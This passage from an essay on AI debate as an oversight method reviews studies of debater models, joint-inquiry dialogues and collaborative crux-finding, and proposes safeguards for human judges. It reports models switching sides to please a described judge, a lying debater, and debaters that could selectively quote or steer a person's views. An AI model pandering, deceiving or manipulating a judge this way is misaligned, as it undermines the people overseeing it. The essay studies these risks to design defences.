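All these percentages compare a judge's answer with one the researchers already had, but the researchers have no such answer for the street cameras. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* explains that debate is meant for questions where nobody has another source of truth, but without one, researchers can't measure whether the debate produced the right answer. They could ask the resident what she thinks a month later, but the debate may have changed her mind for the worse, and nobody can observe what she would think after unlimited reflection.

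In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They couldn't score the judge's accuracy on these, so they studied what made debaters win. Four older AI models debated each other, and another AI model judged.

Before some of the debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with the model's own view, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side this judge would favor, but rarely switched when they had no description. The actual judge had instructions to be objective, so the result shows that the models tried to please the judge but doesn't show whether they succeeded. However, a debater that had just questioned the resident about privacy would know far more about her than it could learn from a short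 description.

Debaters also did better when they spoke second and when they argued for their own opinion. But when another model compared arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against the debater's opinion as clearer and more relevant, so winning was evidently a poor measure of how good an argument was.

The judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study chose the same side of a given dilemma in 78 to 86 per cent of repeated trials, depending on the format, although the debaters and arguments varied. The researchers suspect that it was mostly following opinions it already had, but without an answer key they can't tell whether it was instead recognising the better case each time.

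Researchers can still detect some bad verdicts without knowing the right one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. Nobody knew which applicants deserved an interview, but the names affected employers' responses, and most people agree that they shouldn't have. Similarly, the resident's verdict on the cameras shouldn't depend on which debater spoke second.

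### Inquiry instead of a contest

If the wish to win is the problem, one solution is to remove it. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems should reason together instead of trying to persuade each other. Participants in a joint inquiry should attack their own arguments if they see a flaw in them, which the rules of a persuasion dialogue forbid.

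Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give an example that borrows a move from Socrates, for which they cite Vlastos. A user says that abortion should be illegal because all humans have a right to life. The system asks what she thinks of the death penalty, and she says she is in favour. It points out the contradiction, and she revises her principle so that people who kill others lose the right to life. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues stress that the system's role is to explore the possible ethical positions with her, not to persuade her of one.

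This is a better use of a contradiction than most of Plato's, because the user decides what to change. She could instead have given up her support for the death penalty. But she may have invented her revised view on the spot to escape the contradiction, and a question about killing in self-defence would test it. That matters because the proposal would have AI systems learn people's preferences from such conversations and act on them later. The system can also steer her. In the longer version of the example, it raises a woman's right to choose and then offers studies linking that right to lower poverty, so everything it brings up counts against the user's opening claim.

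Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues propose a research plan that they haven't tested on people. They also assume that both parties are honest and mention everything relevant, which is a strong assumption to make about an AI system when its users are trying to check its honesty.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested cooperation between two AI experts that start with different answers to a difficult exam question. In each round, both look for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI model makes the final decision.

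Across 620 questions, weaker judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time on average when the two experts cooperated, compared with 49.2 per cent after a debate. They were right 57.0 per cent of the time when they read what the experts wrote independently, so debate seems to have made the evidence harder to use. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with cooperation.

Cooperation worked mainly because the experts settled the question themselves. When they agreed, one of the judges accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both experts settle on the wrong answer, and a judge who almost always accepts their agreement will rarely correct the mistake. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are basically honest.

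Two AI systems could usefully agree on how often the street cameras find missing children. If they agreed that safety matters more than privacy, the resident would learn only what the AI systems think. The search for a crux is still worth adopting, because the two systems could find that her answers conflict over whether being identified is bad in itself, and leave that question to her.

### Safeguards from the dialogues

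Plato's dialogues suggest four protections for a judge who has to answer questions. None of the studies above tested them in that setting, but some of the results bear on whether they would work.

Socrates offered to let Polus take back an admission, and the judge should be free to do the same, because she may still be discovering what she thinks. When the resident sees where claim 1 leads, for example, she might say that she meant only that the police shouldn't *keep records* of innocent people. Debaters should be held to what they have said, because a debater who changes its story may be escaping refutation. In the digit experiment, the honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when it didn't.

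The judge would also need time and a written record, both of which Allen's program gives its users. But a judge who can retract what she has said can protect a verdict she favours by withdrawing whatever conflicts with it, so the record should show what she withdrew and when.

A second safeguard is a rival with an equal right to question the judge. Rahman and colleagues found that a rival greatly reduced the number of people with mainstream views who were talked out of a correct answer. The rival has to argue for a different result. The two brothers in the *Euthydemus* take turns questioning a boy, but they share an aim, so having two of them only makes it worse for him. Irving and colleagues suggest running two debates with the speaking order reversed, which would offset the advantage of going second. Both debaters should also present a positive case, because Barnes and colleagues found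 that an honest debater did worse when it could only attack the other's framing of the problem.

One rule of cross-examination would need to change when debaters question a human judge. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask its opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it chooses. This is fair to an honest debater, who should answer consistently. But a person who is unsure about her values may well give different answers, and a debater could quote only the convenient one, so its rival should see them all. Even then, two debaters built on the same model might both fail to mention the option of letting the police search the cameras only with a warrant.

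The third safeguard is to check whether the questioner could have led the judge to the opposite verdict. A single judge would remember the first conversation during the second, so the cleanest test would randomly assign many people to a questioner who favours "forbid" or one who favours "allow". If, say, 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second choose "forbid", the choice of questioner has moved the result by 30 points. Lyu and colleagues found with their two chatbots that such differences can be large. For an individual judge, Irving and colleagues propose the simpler check of asking for her opinion after each statement. If her opinion still changes with every new statement at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question.

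A small difference between the groups would be more reassuring about the questioners than about the judges. People with a firm prejudice would give both questioners the same verdict, and so would people whom both had misled about the facts.

The fourth safeguard is a private retest, which could have shown how shame affected Polus's answers. Someone would question the judge again later, in different words and without either debater present, and compare her answers with those she gave in private before the debate. Even a lasting change might not mean she had discovered something about her values, since the effect of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots also partly lasted.

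In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, people were no more accurate after discussing a debate in small groups (62.2 per cent) than before (63.0 per cent). Combining judgments that people had made separately gave the best results.

The later questions should also cover new cases. If the resident really believes that the police shouldn't track people they have no reason to suspect, she should have doubts about cameras that record every number plate. Carro and colleagues did something similar with factual claims when they asked people about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. People answered correctly 58.4 per cent of the time, but that could have been luck.
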